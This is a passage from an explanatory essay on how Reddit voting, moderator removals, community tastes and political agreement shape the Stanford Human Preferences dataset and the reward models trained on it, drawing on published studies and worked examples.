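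The finding also rests on predicted scores for rewritten comments, not on real votes. The predictor's training data probably contained few jokes from r/askscience, because moderators remove them and the team excluded deleted comments. More importantly, the rewritten comments kept the original information, so the experiment estimates the effect of giving the same answer in a lighter tone, not the effect of posting a joke that contains no answer.

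A lighter tone can make an answer more useful. In the invented example, 1,500 people finished the long answer. If an amusing opening persuaded another 800 to finish it, and 20% of those who finished still upvoted it, the answer would get 460 votes, more than the joke. Humor may also comfort the person who asked, since someone who has just ruined a wedding cake may want reassurance as well as instructions.

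A voter who rewards a funny answer may be rewarding a good one, and workplace research gives this idea some support. Kuutila and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues that linked positive humor at work to better performance, higher satisfaction and less stress. These are associations among coworkers who know each other, so they are only a loose guide to strangers on Reddit.

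For SHP, the most direct measure is the win-rate change for jokes, which is how much more or less often a comment wins its pair when it contains a joke, with length held constant. This measure can't separate jokes that accompany an answer from jokes that replace one. Under the question about extracting seeds from ten pounds of raspberries, a comment that recommends an enzyme and adds a quip would count as containing a joke, and so would one that only makes fun of the tweezers.

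## How much does the rewarded style differ between communities?

Voters in r/askscience prefer serious comments, while those in r/wallstreetbets have come to prefer funnier ones. A description of what Reddit as a whole rewards therefore averages over communities that disagree, and it may fit few of them well. SHP combines labels from 18 communities, so how much they disagree affects what a model can learn from the dataset.

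### How much of a score comes from the text?

The top-scoring comments can differ between communities for reasons unrelated to taste, such as the head start that early comments get. In *Talking to the crowd*, Jaech, Zayats and colleagues (2015) reduced this problem by comparing comments posted close together. For each of six subreddits, they trained a separate program to pick which of ten consecutive comments in a thread ended up with the highest score.

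One version of each program used only the comments' timing and their position in the thread. Another could also use features of the text (such as length, tone and similarity to the post) and of the author (such as past scores). The table shows how often each version picked the top comment.

| Subreddit | Random choice | Timing and position | All features |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| askmen | 18.2% | 31.4% | 29.1% |
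| askscience | 15.9% | 21.8% | 25.3% |
| askwomen | 17.6% | 24.9% | 28.0% |
| fitness | 19.4% | 22.1% | 27.3% |
| politics | 18.5% | 24.7% | 26.4% |
| worldnews | 15.4% | 24.5% | 23.3% |

Random choice succeeds more than one time in ten because comments often tie for first place. Predictions based on timing and position did better than random choice in every subreddit, even among comments posted close together in time. The added features helped in four of the six subreddits, and the largest gain was 5.2 percentage points in r/fitness.

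In r/askmen and r/worldnews, the added features made the results slightly worse, perhaps because the program fitted accidental patterns in its training threads. Voters there may still have responded to the wording. Jaech and colleagues report no margins of error, and many of their features were simple word counts and word lists, which capture less than a current language model does.

Timing also makes newer models much more accurate. Park and colleagues trained score predictors for 13 subreddits. Accuracy fell from about 74% to 66.1% without timing, and to 61.7% without the post as well. A fair part of the score in every community therefore reflects something other than taste.

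A commenter's reputation mattered most in r/askscience. Jaech and colleagues measured reputation with a "k-index", where a user with an index of 20 has written 20 comments that scored at least 20. The participant with the highest index wrote the top comment in 9.3% of askscience threads, compared with 3.9% of askmen threads and 0.3% of politics threads.

These percentages exaggerate the contrast. Askscience threads averaged 8.8 comments and askmen threads 58.3, so any one participant was more likely to write the top comment in askscience. The ranking test avoids this problem by always using ten comments, and author features still helped most in askscience. Readers who can't check a scientific answer may reasonably judge it by who wrote it. But SHP doesn't record authors, so a reward model trained on it could only link those votes to something in the text.

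The team also trained programs to tell comments with positive scores from comments with negative ones. The programs were right 95.5% of the time in r/politics and 93.3% in r/worldnews, but 44.5% in r/askscience, where guessing would give 50%. Voters in the two news forums apparently downvote a recognizable style of writing. Voters in r/askscience may instead be downvoting wrong answers, which can be worded as politely as right ones.

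SHP excludes comments that readers on balance disliked, so its pairs don't include this easy contrast. Separating high scores from middling ones is closer to the SHP task, and the programs that did this averaged only 61.7%.

### Does one model fit every community?

A more direct way to measure disagreement is to train one model on all communities and a separate model on each. If voters everywhere rewarded the same things, the pooled model should do at least as well as the separate ones, because it has far more examples.

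Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *VASTU*, using 75,000 comments from 15 subreddits on gaming, science, questions and answers, advice, and politics. Three of these subreddits (r/askscience, r/AskHistorians and r/legaladvice) are also in SHP, where they supply about 11% of the pairs. The comments date from May 2016 to February 2017, and the communities' tastes may have changed since.

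The team counted a comment as highly valued if its score was above the 95th percentile for its subreddit, and as low if it was below the 70th. They discarded everything in between and took equal numbers of high and low comments from each community. An appendix instead describes the low group as the bottom 30%. Separate cutoffs for each subreddit keep large communities, where scores run higher, from supplying all the highly valued comments.

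The results are in AUROC, which is how often a model ranks a random high comment above a random low one (0.5 for guessing). Logistic regression and XGBoost, the simpler models in the table, use computed features such as tone and readability. BERT and ModernBERT are language models that also process the text itself.

| Model | One pooled model | Separate local models, average |
|---|---:|---:|
| Logistic regression | 0.65 | 0.69 |
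| XGBoost | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| BERT | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| ModernBERT | 0.73 | 0.74 |

The local models did better in every row, although each had at most 4,000 training comments and the pooled models had up to 60,000. Goyal and colleagues conclude that a single model of quality for a whole platform may be inherently limited. The top result gives that conclusion little support, because the local models' lead of 0.01 is small compared with the standard deviation of 0.04 between communities.

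However, the gap can be small even when the communities' standards differ substantially. A flexible model can use vocabulary to distinguish comments about tax from comments about a video game, and apply a different standard to each. Logistic regression gives each feature the same weight in every community, so conflicting standards should affect it most, and it did have the largest gap, 0.04. That gap is probably the better sign of disagreement.

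A reward model trained on SHP could learn one taste for baking questions and another for legal ones. It might then apply the wrong taste to a question unlike any in its training data.

DialogRPT, a model trained to predict comment scores across Reddit, did much worse. It reached only 0.59 on the VASTU comments, below the pooled logistic regression. DialogRPT is an older model, which may explain some of the gap.

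All of these figures come from comparing a community's favorites with its ordinary comments. The local ModernBERT models' score rose to 0.79 when the team narrowed the high group to the top 1% and fell to 0.70 when they widened it to the top 10%. SHP includes pairs that differ by a single vote, which should be even harder to tell apart.

Local models had a larger advantage in a study of posts. *The Language of Approval* (Goyal, Lambert and Chandrasekharan, 2026) used 11 million posts from 100 subreddits from May to September 2020. Its local models averaged 0.726 at identifying high-scoring posts, compared with 0.654 for the pooled model. The difference was largest, at 0.10 to 0.23, in communities such as r/pcmasterrace, r/nosleep and r/DnD.

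The pooled model still led by 0.10 to 0.17 in ten subreddits, including r/selfie and r/PrequelMemes. The team suggests that votes there depend heavily on images, so the text of one community's posts gives a model too little to learn from.

The team also measured how far each community's language was from the Reddit average. The distance was about 50% greater in the ten subreddits with the largest gains from local training than in the ten with the largest losses. The loss from pooling therefore depends on which communities developers combine, and is probably larger for a baking and a physics community than for two baking communities.

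### Which styles do communities disagree about?

Writing about personal experience seems to help in some communities and hurt in others. XGBoost works from named features, so the VASTU team could measure how much each one contributed to its predictions. Words such as "I" pushed predictions towards "highly valued" in advice communities (an average contribution of +0.098) and away from it in science (−0.070) and question-and-answer communities (−0.066). Someone asking about a leaking pipe may want to hear from a person who has fixed one, whereas an answer about black holes shouldn't depend on the writer's own experience.

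Kind language (politeness, agreement and support combined) made the largest positive contribution of any feature in advice communities (+0.121), but its contribution was negative in gaming (−0.056), science (−0.048) and politics (−0.029). Asking questions contributed positively in question-and-answer communities (+0.049) and negatively in advice communities (−0.067), where people presumably want direct advice.

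These are patterns in a fairly weak model's predictions and don't show that the wording caused the votes. The averages also reflect both how the model treats a feature and how much of it the comments contain. The groups combine some unlike communities, too. The question-and-answer group contains both r/AskHistorians and r/AskWomen, where people are often asked about their own lives, so its average penalty for "I" could hide opposite preferences.

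Park and colleagues came closer to measuring the effect of style itself by using rewritten comments that varied in formality as well as humor. In three political communities, the estimated score was about the same for formal and neutral versions but dropped steeply as the wording became more casual. r/libertarian preferred formal comments more strongly than r/republican or r/democrats did.

In this experiment, "very casual" included swearing and sentences with missing words, so the drop may not come from a relaxed tone alone. The rewriting was also least convincing in politics. People familiar with the communities judged 58% of the rewritten political comments suitable for posting there and 13% to be written by a human, compared with 91% and 78% for science comments.

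The science results are therefore more reliable. r/askscience preferred supportive comments more strongly than its parody, r/shittyaskscience, did. Both nominally cover the same subject, so this comparison comes closer than most to isolating a difference in taste. All 13 communities preferred supportive comments to hostile ones, though the strength of that preference varied.

In *PrefPalette*, Li, Sclar and colleagues (2025) compared a wider range of communities and traits. They had a large language model rewrite comments at five levels of each of 19 attributes, such as humor, empathy and verbosity, and used the results to train small models to recognize each attribute. They then used votes from 2022 to train another model to predict which of two real comments scored higher. This model weights each attribute according to context, and averaging the weights over a community shows which attributes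 most influence the model's predictions there. The table gives the extremes among 45 communities.

| Attribute | Most influence | Least influence |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | AskHistorians | NoStupidQuestions |
| Directness | awfuleverything | AskHistorians |
| Sarcasm | MaliciousCompliance | HighQualityGifs |
| Supportiveness | raisedbynarcissists | DiWHY |

Most of this fits what the communities are for. r/AskHistorians expects thorough answers, r/MaliciousCompliance collects stories of people who obey bad orders to the letter, and r/raisedbynarcissists is a support group.

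But a weight shows only how much an attribute influences the prediction, not whether voters like it. Empathy, for instance, had one of the two highest weights in r/dataisbeautiful, a forum for charts. Voters there may reward empathy or dislike it, or the model may use it as a stand-in for something else.

Li and colleagues checked whether a few attributes were associated with higher or lower scores. Longer comments scored higher in r/AskHistorians, with a correlation of 0.12, while in r/HighQualityGifs the correlation was −0.06. The signs fit the weights, but a correlation of 0.12 means length explains only about 1.4% of the variation in scores. Adding all 19 attributes to the model raised its average accuracy from 83.7% to 84.9%, so they account for only a small part of what it had learned.

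Votes are also much more predictable in some communities than in others. The model picked the higher-scored comment 91.6% of the time in r/AskHistorians and 80.2% in r/explainlikeimfive, both of which are in SHP, but only 69.4% in r/NoStupidQuestions. A pooled dataset therefore mixes communities that differ widely in how well the text predicts the votes.

The model's average accuracy also fell from 84.9% to 69.3% on comments from January 2023, immediately after its training period. The communities' tastes may have shifted, or the model may have relied on topics that people had stopped discussing.

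Differences in votes may also understate differences in taste, because people adjust their writing before anyone votes on it. Park and colleagues followed users who commented in more than one community and found that people who wrote in r/wallstreetbets were more polite, supportive and formal in r/stocks, and less sarcastic and humorous. Voters in r/stocks therefore seldom see a typical r/wallstreetbets comment, so their votes provide little evidence of how they would treat one.

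### Do any traits win votes everywhere?

Clear writing is the best candidate for a trait rewarded across communities. Goyal and colleagues estimated how much various traits change a post's odds of reaching the top quarter of scores in its subreddit that month. They compared each high-scoring post with three from the bottom half, from the same subreddit and day.

The estimates below are for a one-standard-deviation increase, a fairly ordinary difference between two posts. The last column applies each odds ratio to a starting chance of 25%, the share of high-scoring posts in a sample with three comparison posts for every high-scoring one.

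| Trait of the post | Odds ratio | Chance of a high score, from 25% |
|---|---:|---:|
| Invites broad discussion rather than asking for narrow help | 1.43 | 32% |
| Readability | 1.40 | 32% |
| General informality | 0.98 | 24.6% |
| Hedging ("maybe", "perhaps") | 0.97 | 24.4% |
| Toxicity | 0.95 | 24.1% |
| Share of sentences that are questions | 0.71 | 19% |

Readability here means short words and short sentences. Its effect was larger for accounts less than 90 days old, with an odds ratio of 1.65. Hedging and informality hardly mattered by comparison. "General informality" is what remains after the team separated out specific kinds of informal language. One of those kinds, words of agreement such as "OK", slightly raised the odds.

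The team describes these effects as causal, assuming that among posts alike in community, timing and the author's record, the remaining differences in language are effectively random. They acknowledge that nobody can test this. The assumption would fail if, for example, people with better stories also told them more clearly, since votes for the story would then count as votes for clarity.

More importantly for preference pairs, the study covers votes on posts, not on answers. Posts full of questions scored badly across these 100 communities, but most of SHP's communities exist for asking questions, and the votes in its pairs are for the replies. Hedging in a post carried a small penalty, but we can't infer from that how readers treat a doctor who answers "it may be an infection". The findings bear more directly on which questions enter SHP, since the Stanford team started from the top-scoring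 posts. If narrow requests for help score lower in SHP's communities too, they make up a smaller share of the dataset than of what people post.

The odds ratios are averages over 100 communities, so a ratio near 1, like the one for hedging, could mean either that no community cares much about hedging or that some reward it and others punish it.

Readability also had a broadly positive influence in the VASTU comments, especially in politics (+0.059) and science (+0.057). This is compatible with r/AskHistorians' preference for long answers, because a long answer can consist of short sentences.

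The evidence on toxicity is less consistent. Hostile wording lowered the odds for posts, and Park and colleagues' 13 communities all preferred supportive comments. But when the VASTU team ranked comments by toxicity alone, from least to most toxic, the AUROC was 0.45, so highly valued comments were, if anything, slightly more toxic. Both results can hold if people upvote angry comments for their arguments but would have preferred calmer wording. The toxicity detector may also misclassify friendly swearing as hostile.

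### What does a general idea of quality miss?

Developers sometimes ask a language model to judge answers instead of collecting votes. VASTU tested how well GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini could predict a community's taste by asking them whether each comment would be among the community's top 5%. GPT-4o did best, with an AUROC of 0.62, when given a description of the community and the comment being replied to. Asking the models to reason step by step didn't reliably help.

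Two much smaller models, with four billion parameters each, did better after training on the communities' votes. They scored 0.64 and 0.65 when given only the comment, and 0.70 and 0.71 when given the same context as GPT-4o. OpenAI has since released far stronger models than the three in this test, so a newer model could score above 0.62 with prompting alone.

With plain prompts, the models missed more than 80% of the comments that voters had valued highly. This may be partly because the prompt asked about the top 5%, while half of the test comments were in that group. A model that took the 5% literally would answer "low" far too often. More elaborate prompts cut the share of missed comments by nearly 30 percentage points.

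The team also read 150 of GPT-4o's mistakes, ten from each community, and sorted them into six types:

- It misjudged what the community likes, for example by dismissing inside jokes in gaming forums as irrelevant.
- It treated short, punchy or obvious comments as low in effort.
- It found replies unclear when they depended on the rest of the thread.
- It applied the wrong standard of evidence, sometimes too strict and sometimes too loose.
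- It took jokes and sarcasm literally or dismissed them.
- It marked comments down for profanity that the community accepts.

GPT-4o saw only the comment in these cases, so its trouble with replies is unsurprising. The missing context may also explain some of the local tastes it misjudged. The team suspects that training taught the model to equate desirable content with sanitized content, but they didn't test this.

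GPT-4o mispredicted these votes, but it may still have judged helpfulness correctly. When gamers upvote a profane one-liner and GPT-4o rates it low, a developer who wants useful answers might prefer GPT-4o's judgment. In expert communities such as r/AskHistorians, however, votes were the better guide, because GPT-4o overrated comments that sounded authoritative but were factually wrong or missed an important nuance.

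## How does moderator removal change what the votes show?

Votes in r/AskHistorians were a better guide to accuracy than GPT-4o, but this was partly because of moderation. Moderators delete jokes, opinions and small talk, so voters mostly choose among the comments that remain.

Moderators can delete comments in any subreddit, and researchers who collect a thread later usually get only the comments that were left up. The scores then show which of those comments voters preferred, but not how they would have voted on the removed ones.

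### What disappears before the data is collected?

Information can disappear at each step between posting and data collection:

1. Many subreddits use AutoModerator, a program that checks comments against rules such as lists of banned words. If it removes a comment immediately, nobody votes on it, and there is no record of what readers would have thought.
2. Readers vote on other comments before a moderator has seen them. If a moderator then removes one, its votes disappear from the data, but their effects may remain. A joke that spent three hours at the top of a thread may have cost the answers below it votes that they never recover.
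3. The moderator decides whether the comment stays, and often removes the replies along with it, whatever they contain.
4. Later readers vote only on what is left. Someone who would have upvoted the joke may upvote an answer instead, or leave without voting.
5. A researcher collects the thread, perhaps years later. By then Reddit shows the word "removed" in place of the comment's text.

Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues (2018), in *The Internet's Hidden Rules*, got around the last problem by saving comments as people posted them and checking a day later which ones moderators had removed. Moderators had told them that most removals happen within 24 hours. Between May 2016 and March 2017 they found 4.6 million removed comments, about 23% of which were replies to other removed comments. This method recovers the text but not the missing votes, since a comment removed after an hour wasn't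 online long enough to reach a normal score.

Moderators also remove many posts. Vargo, Hopp and Masullo, in *Deciding to Delete Posts on Reddit*, sampled 1,092,286 posts from 100 of the most active subreddits in 2021 and 2022. Moderators had removed 23.4% of them, and the users who posted them had deleted another 23.8%. Only 47.5% had not been deleted, removed or moderated in any other way.

### What does a model learn about jokes that moderators delete?

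Suppose the members of two baking communities dislike jokes equally. In each, someone asks why their bread won't rise and gets a full answer, a short answer and a joke.

In the first community, a moderator deletes the joke within minutes. The full answer ends up with 40 points and the short one with 12, so a researcher can make only one pair, with the full answer ranked above the short one. In the second community, moderators leave the joke up and readers vote it down to −5. The same thread then yields three pairs, and the joke is the lower-ranked answer in two of them.

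A reward model trained on the second community's pairs learns to rate the joke lower. The first community bans jokes, so none appear in its pairs, and training on those pairs doesn't penalize a model for rating jokes highly. The community's dislike of jokes therefore has no direct influence on how the model rates them. Those ratings will come from the model's earlier training on general text, or from other communities in the dataset where jokes score well.

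SHP would miss the second community's verdict too, because the joke falls below its minimum score.

Deletion can also make jokes look better than they are. If moderators delete bare jokes but allow jokes in thorough answers, most of the surviving comments with jokes will be thorough answers, which tend to outscore the comments they are paired with. A reward model trained on these votes could learn that jokes help, even though moderators delete most of them. Comparing comments of equal length would remove only part of this effect, because a thorough answer may also be more accurate than other comments of its length.

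### What do moderators delete?

To find out which kinds of comments moderators delete, Chandrasekharan and colleagues studied 2.8 million comments removed from the 100 subreddits with the most removals. For each subreddit, they trained a program to predict which comments its moderators would remove. They then ran all 100 programs on every removed comment, grouped the subreddits whose programs agreed, and read examples to work out which norm the comments broke.

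Researchers identified eight norms across Reddit, 21 in groups of subreddits and 15 in single subreddits. The site-wide norms forbid slurs, personal attacks, pornographic links and abuse of moderators, among other things. A dataset about helpfulness loses little when such comments are removed, but a model can't learn to reject them from that dataset.

The narrower norms matter more here because some of them cover jokes and anecdotes that voters might have liked. The study includes five of SHP's communities.

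| Communities in SHP | Share of SHP pairs | Removals that set them or their group apart |
|---|---:|---|
| changemyview, legaladvice, askhistorians | 17.8% | Jokes and sarcasm, personal reactions and opinions, small talk |
| explainlikeimfive | 5.6% | Meme replies, comments that only say thanks |
| askscience | 3.9% | Personal anecdotes, comments that only say thanks, high-school science theories |

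SHP's other 13 communities, which supply about 73% of its pairs, are not among the 100, so the study doesn't show whether moderators in askculinary or askengineers delete jokes.

Stack Overflow's moderators usually delete thank-you comments, according to *Norm violation in online communities* (2020). The study counted 3,221 comments from a single day that moderators or the commenters themselves later deleted. Deleting thanks removes some of the best evidence that an answer worked. Some thanks are only polite, but a researcher could have used the rest to check whether the highest-scoring answer was the one that helped.

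The list of norms is less certain than the number of removals. The prediction programs averaged 71.4% on F1, a measure of accuracy, while a program that flagged every comment would have scored about 67%. The researchers couldn't identify the norm behind 32 of the 100 topics they examined. They also inferred most norms for groups of subreddits, so r/legaladvice may tolerate jokes that most of its group would delete. They describe the deleted jokes as "(failed)" attempts, so moderators may be leaving the funnier ones up.

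### The case of r/AskHistorians

r/AskHistorians shows how hard it is to separate voters' taste from moderators' rules. Longer comments score higher there, as Li and colleagues found, which looks like a taste for thoroughness. But if moderators have already deleted most of the quick remarks, that result mainly compares acceptable answers with each other. Voters might have rejected the quick remarks, or they might have sent them to the top.

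Strict moderation also reduces a community's weight in a pooled dataset. A thread with 20 usable comments could yield up to 190 pairs. If moderators remove 15 of them, the remaining five yield at most ten, so removing 75% of the comments eliminates about 95% of the possible pairs. This may be one reason r/AskHistorians supplies so few of SHP's pairs. The communities that work hardest to keep out bad answers may therefore have the least influence on a model trained on the whole dataset.

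### Why do moderators remove comments that voters like?

Moderators argue that votes alone would not protect quality. In *Mind Your Ps and Qs* (Lambert, Mok and colleagues, 2025), one moderator said that high scores may reflect what a "silent lurking majority" can consume quickly, whereas good content takes longer to engage with. The joke in the earlier example outscored a long answer for this reason. A moderator who deletes such a joke early keeps it from outscoring the answer and stops its high score from attracting more votes.

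Removal may also improve what people write afterwards. Research described by the University of Florida found that users broke fewer rules after a removal and that their later posts earned more upvotes, especially if they had received an explanation. People who saw others' posts removed seemed to learn too. But Lambert and colleagues cite research in which explanations didn't reduce how often onlookers had their own posts removed, and *Towards Intersectional Moderation* (2023) describes the effects of removal on community health as mixed. If removal does deter people, some jokes are never written, so they would be missing even from a dataset that saved every comment as soon as it was posted.

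Stanford chose well-moderated subreddits for SHP partly to keep out harassment and bigotry. That seems sensible for a dataset about helpfulness, since moderators have removed some popular but distracting comments that could otherwise have been the preferred answer in a pair. But the pairs also contain fewer bad answers for a model to learn to reject.

### How often do moderators and voters agree?

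Lambert and colleagues watched five Reddit moderators, four of them with six to 14 years' experience, look for contributions they wanted to encourage. A browser extension labeled posts and comments from "Highly desirable" to "Highly undesirable". The labels were predictions of popularity from programs trained on each community's past scores, though they sound like judgments of quality.

The moderators used high predictions to narrow the search, then relied mostly on the content, the author's history and their own judgment. Four of the 13 posts they chose, and about 30% of the comments, had one of the two "undesirable" labels. Those labels cover the bottom 40% of predictions by design, so random choices would have included about 40% "undesirable" items. The moderators therefore agreed with the predictions only a little more than chance. That small difference may come from the extension, since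 four of the five moderators used the predictions to sort or filter what they saw.

This is weak evidence that moderators disagree with voters, because there were only 13 posts and the labels were not real votes. The programs ranked a high-scoring comment above a low-scoring one only about 60% of the time, compared with 75% for posts, so many of the mismatches could be the programs' mistakes. The moderators often assumed they were, but Lambert and colleagues point out that some may reflect real differences between moderators and their communities.

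Moderators and voters can also appear to disagree when a post scores low because few voters saw it, rather than because they disliked it. Two of the moderators wanted to look for posts with a high predicted score and a low actual one, which one of them called "undervalued gems". r/AskHistorians already compiles a weekly thread of overlooked posts.

Vargo and colleagues tested on a much larger scale whether moderators tend to remove unpopular posts. They estimated an odds ratio of 1.00 for score, meaning no change in the odds of removal, and concluded that popularity played no meaningful part. That conclusion is too strong, because they rounded the ratio, which is for a difference of only one point. A ratio of 0.996 would round to 1.00, but a post with 100 more points would then have odds of removal a third lower. Removed posts also stop collecting votes, so even a clear link wouldn't show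 that moderators had responded to the score.

### Do moderators remove opinions they disagree with?

Huang, Choi and Wan (2024), in *Politically biased moderation drives echo chamber formation*, found that Reddit moderators were more likely to remove comments that opposed the moderators' own politics. They studied removed comments from 1.2 million users and estimated people's political leanings from their language and connections on the site. Users whose comments moderators had removed later said less about politics in the same community than matched users did.

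Huang told Godfrey (2024), in *U-M study explores how political bias in content moderation on social media*, that the study covered more than a hundred communities and that the bias wasn't limited to one side. Çıtak (2024), in *Study reveals Reddit moderators are censoring opposing views in Subreddits*, reports that users averaged 58 and moderators 62 on a scale from 0 (firmly Republican) to 100 (firmly Democratic). We can't infer much about bias from this small gap, because bias depends on how moderators in each community treat comments they disagree with. Chandrasekharan and colleagues likewise found that moderators removed views for or against Donald Trump, depending on the subreddit.

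According to the abstract, moderators are "significantly more likely" to remove opposing comments. That phrase means chance is an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show how large the difference is. A difference in removal rates also doesn't prove bias, because people who visit an opposing forum to argue may be ruder than its regulars, and a fair moderator would then remove more of their comments.

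An experiment described in Nautilus' *The Anonymous Culture Cops of the Internet* suggests how large such a bias can be, though its participants weren't Reddit moderators. Participants who identified strongly with their political cause removed almost 30% of the comments they disagreed with and about 16% of those they found more agreeable. Participants who identified weakly removed about 20% of both kinds.

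If moderators removed comments from an evenly divided thread at the first group's rates, opposing comments would make up about 45% of those left, so one round of removals shifts the balance only moderately. The shift would grow if people whose comments were removed also stopped posting, as Huang and colleagues' results suggest.

This bias probably has little effect on SHP's cooking and engineering pairs. It could matter in changemyview, where some arguments are political. If moderators there removed an opposing argument, a researcher can't tell from the remaining scores whether voters would have rejected it too.

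## Do votes reward agreement and punish dissent?

Moderators sometimes remove comments because they disagree with them. Voters can similarly keep a comment out of the SHP dataset by downvoting it below the minimum score. It is hard to tell how often they do this out of disagreement, because a high score can reflect agreement with different people, or no agreement at all.

Suppose a landlord asks a housing forum read mostly by tenants whether he can keep a tenant's deposit to pay for repainting. Someone replies that he can't. The reply might score well because most readers take the tenant's side, even though it contradicts the landlord. It might also score well because it already had ten points when most readers arrived, or because it is right about the law.

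Researchers need different evidence for each explanation. To test whether people upvote views they share, researchers have to find out what the voters believe. Whether a reply agrees with the asker is a separate question, because the asker has only one vote on each reply and everyone else may think he is wrong. The influence of a visible score is clearest in experiments that change scores at random and track how people vote afterward.

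### How an outnumbered view drops out of the data

In an invented example, two equally good comments take opposite sides of a question, and 1,000 people read both. Each reader has a 10% chance of upvoting the comment they agree with and a 5% chance of downvoting the other. The table shows the results when readers split 80–20 and 60–40.

| Split among readers | Majority's comment | Dissenting comment |
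|---|---:|---:|
| 80–20 | 80 up, 10 down: +70 | 20 up, 40 down: −20 |
| 60–40 | 60 up, 20 down: +40 | 40 up, 30 down: +10 |

At an 80–20 split, the dissenting comment falls below SHP's minimum score, so the dataset doesn't record the disagreement. At 60–40, the dissenting comment is eligible, but SHP pairs two comments only if the higher-scoring one was posted later. If the dissenting comment was posted first, it can enter the dataset as the less helpful answer, even though the two are equally good. If it was posted second, the pair is excluded. At either split, the dissenting comment can't be labeled the more helpful one.

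With s for the majority's share of the readers, the dissenting comment's net votes are

1,000 × (0.10 × (1 − s) − 0.05 × s) = 100 − 150s

This reaches zero when s is two-thirds. At these voting rates, a view held by fewer than a third of readers disappears from the data. Better writing may not prevent this. If the minority in an 80–20 split upvoted a better-written dissenting comment twice as often, it would get 40 upvotes and 40 downvotes and still miss the minimum.

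Without downvotes, the scores at an 80–20 split would be +80 and +20. The dissenting comment would still score lower, but it would be eligible, so downvotes explain only its exclusion.

The dissenting comment's +10 at 60–40 also doesn't show how divided its readers were. *Something's Brewing! Early Prediction of Controversy-causing Posts from Discussion Features* (2019) uses the percentage of votes that are upvotes to identify controversial posts. SHP includes that percentage for posts but not for comments, so researchers can't use the percentage to tell a contested comment from one that few people noticed.

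### Do people vote for views they share?

Under Reddit's etiquette, users should not "downvote an otherwise acceptable post because you do not personally like it". Only some users follow this advice, according to *Linguistic Characterization of Divisive Topics Online* (2021). The subreddit r/unpopularopinion has its own voting rules, but one user interviewed for *Subreddit R/unpopularopinion* (2019) complained that people ignore them. In his view, they upvote opinions they share but believe the rest of the world rejects.

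People may downvote a dissenting comment for reasons other than disagreement. *Extracting Inter-community Conflicts in Reddit* (2018) lists possible reasons such as breaking a local norm, straying off topic or making little effort. Voters who object to a comment's view would treat an equally good argument for the opposite conclusion better, while voters who object to a bad argument would mark it down even if they shared its conclusion. An ideal experiment would therefore vary the conclusion and the quality of the argument separately, and record what each voter believes.

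Zhao, Yang and Bernstein (2025) came closest to this in *Mapping the Spiral of Silence* by asking people about bare statements of opinion. In their survey, 58 members of twelve political subreddits picked the statement they agreed with on topics such as abortion rights and military spending, then rated how likely they would be to upvote someone else's comment expressing that view. The team analyzed 439 responses.

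Among views they agreed with, participants were likely to upvote 83.0% of those they thought most of the subreddit shared, but only 65.4% of the others. Some participants would apparently withhold an upvote from their own opinion when they felt outnumbered. Participants were also more willing to upvote views they agreed with more strongly. The statements contained hardly any argument, so bad arguments can't explain either result.

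The difference between majority and minority views is less certain than it looks from the percentages. After the team adjusted for strength of agreement and other differences, the remaining gap could have been due to chance (p = 0.07). They also had not planned this analysis in advance. The survey measured how participants intended to vote, not their real votes. It covered only views that participants held, so it can't show whether they would downvote a good argument for a view they reject.

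If the minority in the 80–20 example cut its upvotes by the same proportion as Zhao and colleagues' participants did, the dissenting comment would fall from −20 to about −24. This drop is small compared with the effect of being outnumbered four to one.

Fear of disagreement affected comments more than votes. Participants were likely to post only 27.9% of the views they believed were in the minority, about half the rate for majority views. Anonymous voting partly offsets this, since participants would have upvoted 53.3% of the minority views they were unwilling to post.

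### Does dissent lose in real votes?

Supporters of Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump often talked to each other on r/politics in 2016, but Reddit voters treated the two groups differently. In *No Echo in the Chambers of Political Interactions on Reddit*, De Francisci Morales, Monti and Starnini (2021) identified 4,206 Clinton supporters and 27,012 Trump supporters who wrote there, mainly from their activity in subreddits devoted to one candidate. The two groups replied to each other more often than chance would predict (odds ratio 1.195). The researchers concluded that r/politics was not an echo chamber, where people hear only from their own side.

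Nonetheless, comments by Clinton supporters had much higher scores on average. Trump supporters outnumbered Clinton supporters among the identified writers, but that didn't help their scores, presumably because most voters were outside the sample. A community can therefore expose its members to opposing views and still reward one side. But De Francisci Morales and colleagues didn't compare the quality of the comments. Replies between the two camps were also more negative in tone, so voters may have been reacting partly to hostility.

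Some researchers assume that votes follow political agreement. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) used users' average scores in r/Conservative or r/democrats to check that they shared the community's politics. It excluded anyone with a negative average, on the grounds that the partisan community didn't support them. SHP's creators treat the same kind of score as a measure of helpfulness. Both interpretations can be partly right, but the score alone isn't enough to determine how much of it reflects political agreement.

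In *Deliberate Exposure to Opposing Views and its Association with Behavior and Rewards*, Efstratiou (2024) asked whether partisan communities penalize members who engage with the other side. He took users of four political subreddits who had also posted or commented in r/changemyview between 2016 and 2019. He matched each with a similarly active member of the same political subreddit who had not, and compared their average scores in that subreddit.

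| Home subreddit | Used r/changemyview | Did not use it | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| r/The_Donald (far right) | 6.54 | 7.54 | −13% |
| r/Conservative | 9.38 | 9.62 | −2% |
| r/SandersForPresident | 8.42 | 10.21 | −18% |
| r/ChapoTrapHouse (far left) | 12.25 | 13.29 | −8% |

(The study gives slightly larger differences, from 2.53% to 19.22%, apparently because it divides by the midpoint of the two averages.)

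The open-minded users scored lower in all four communities, though the gap in r/Conservative was small and not statistically significant in some of Efstratiou's tests. The two groups' scores overlapped heavily in every community. They differed mostly in the most popular comments, which came from users who stayed out of r/changemyview.

This comparison doesn't isolate punishment for dissent, because Efstratiou matched users on how much they commented and where, but not on what they wrote. The r/changemyview users shared less partisan news, but they also wrote in a more difficult style and sounded less confident and less hostile. Voters may have objected to the moderate views or just found the comments less fun to read.

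Efstratiou also cites two studies. In one, moderators of r/AskHistorians said in interviews that visitors mostly upvote attractive comments that fit their biases, while more accurate comments get fewer votes. The other followed people who eventually left the QAnon conspiracy community and found that their dissenting comments scored lower and lower before they left. Following the same people over time rules out some differences between writers as the cause, but people losing faith in a community may also become ruder to it, which could also lower their scores.

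### Do voters follow the score they see?

A visible score can sway voters who have no opinion on the subject. In *Social influence bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor reported an experiment on a news site that resembled Reddit. Over five months, they randomly gave some of 101,281 comments an extra upvote or downvote and left the rest alone. Since the extra vote had nothing to do with a comment's quality, any later difference between the groups must come from the vote itself.

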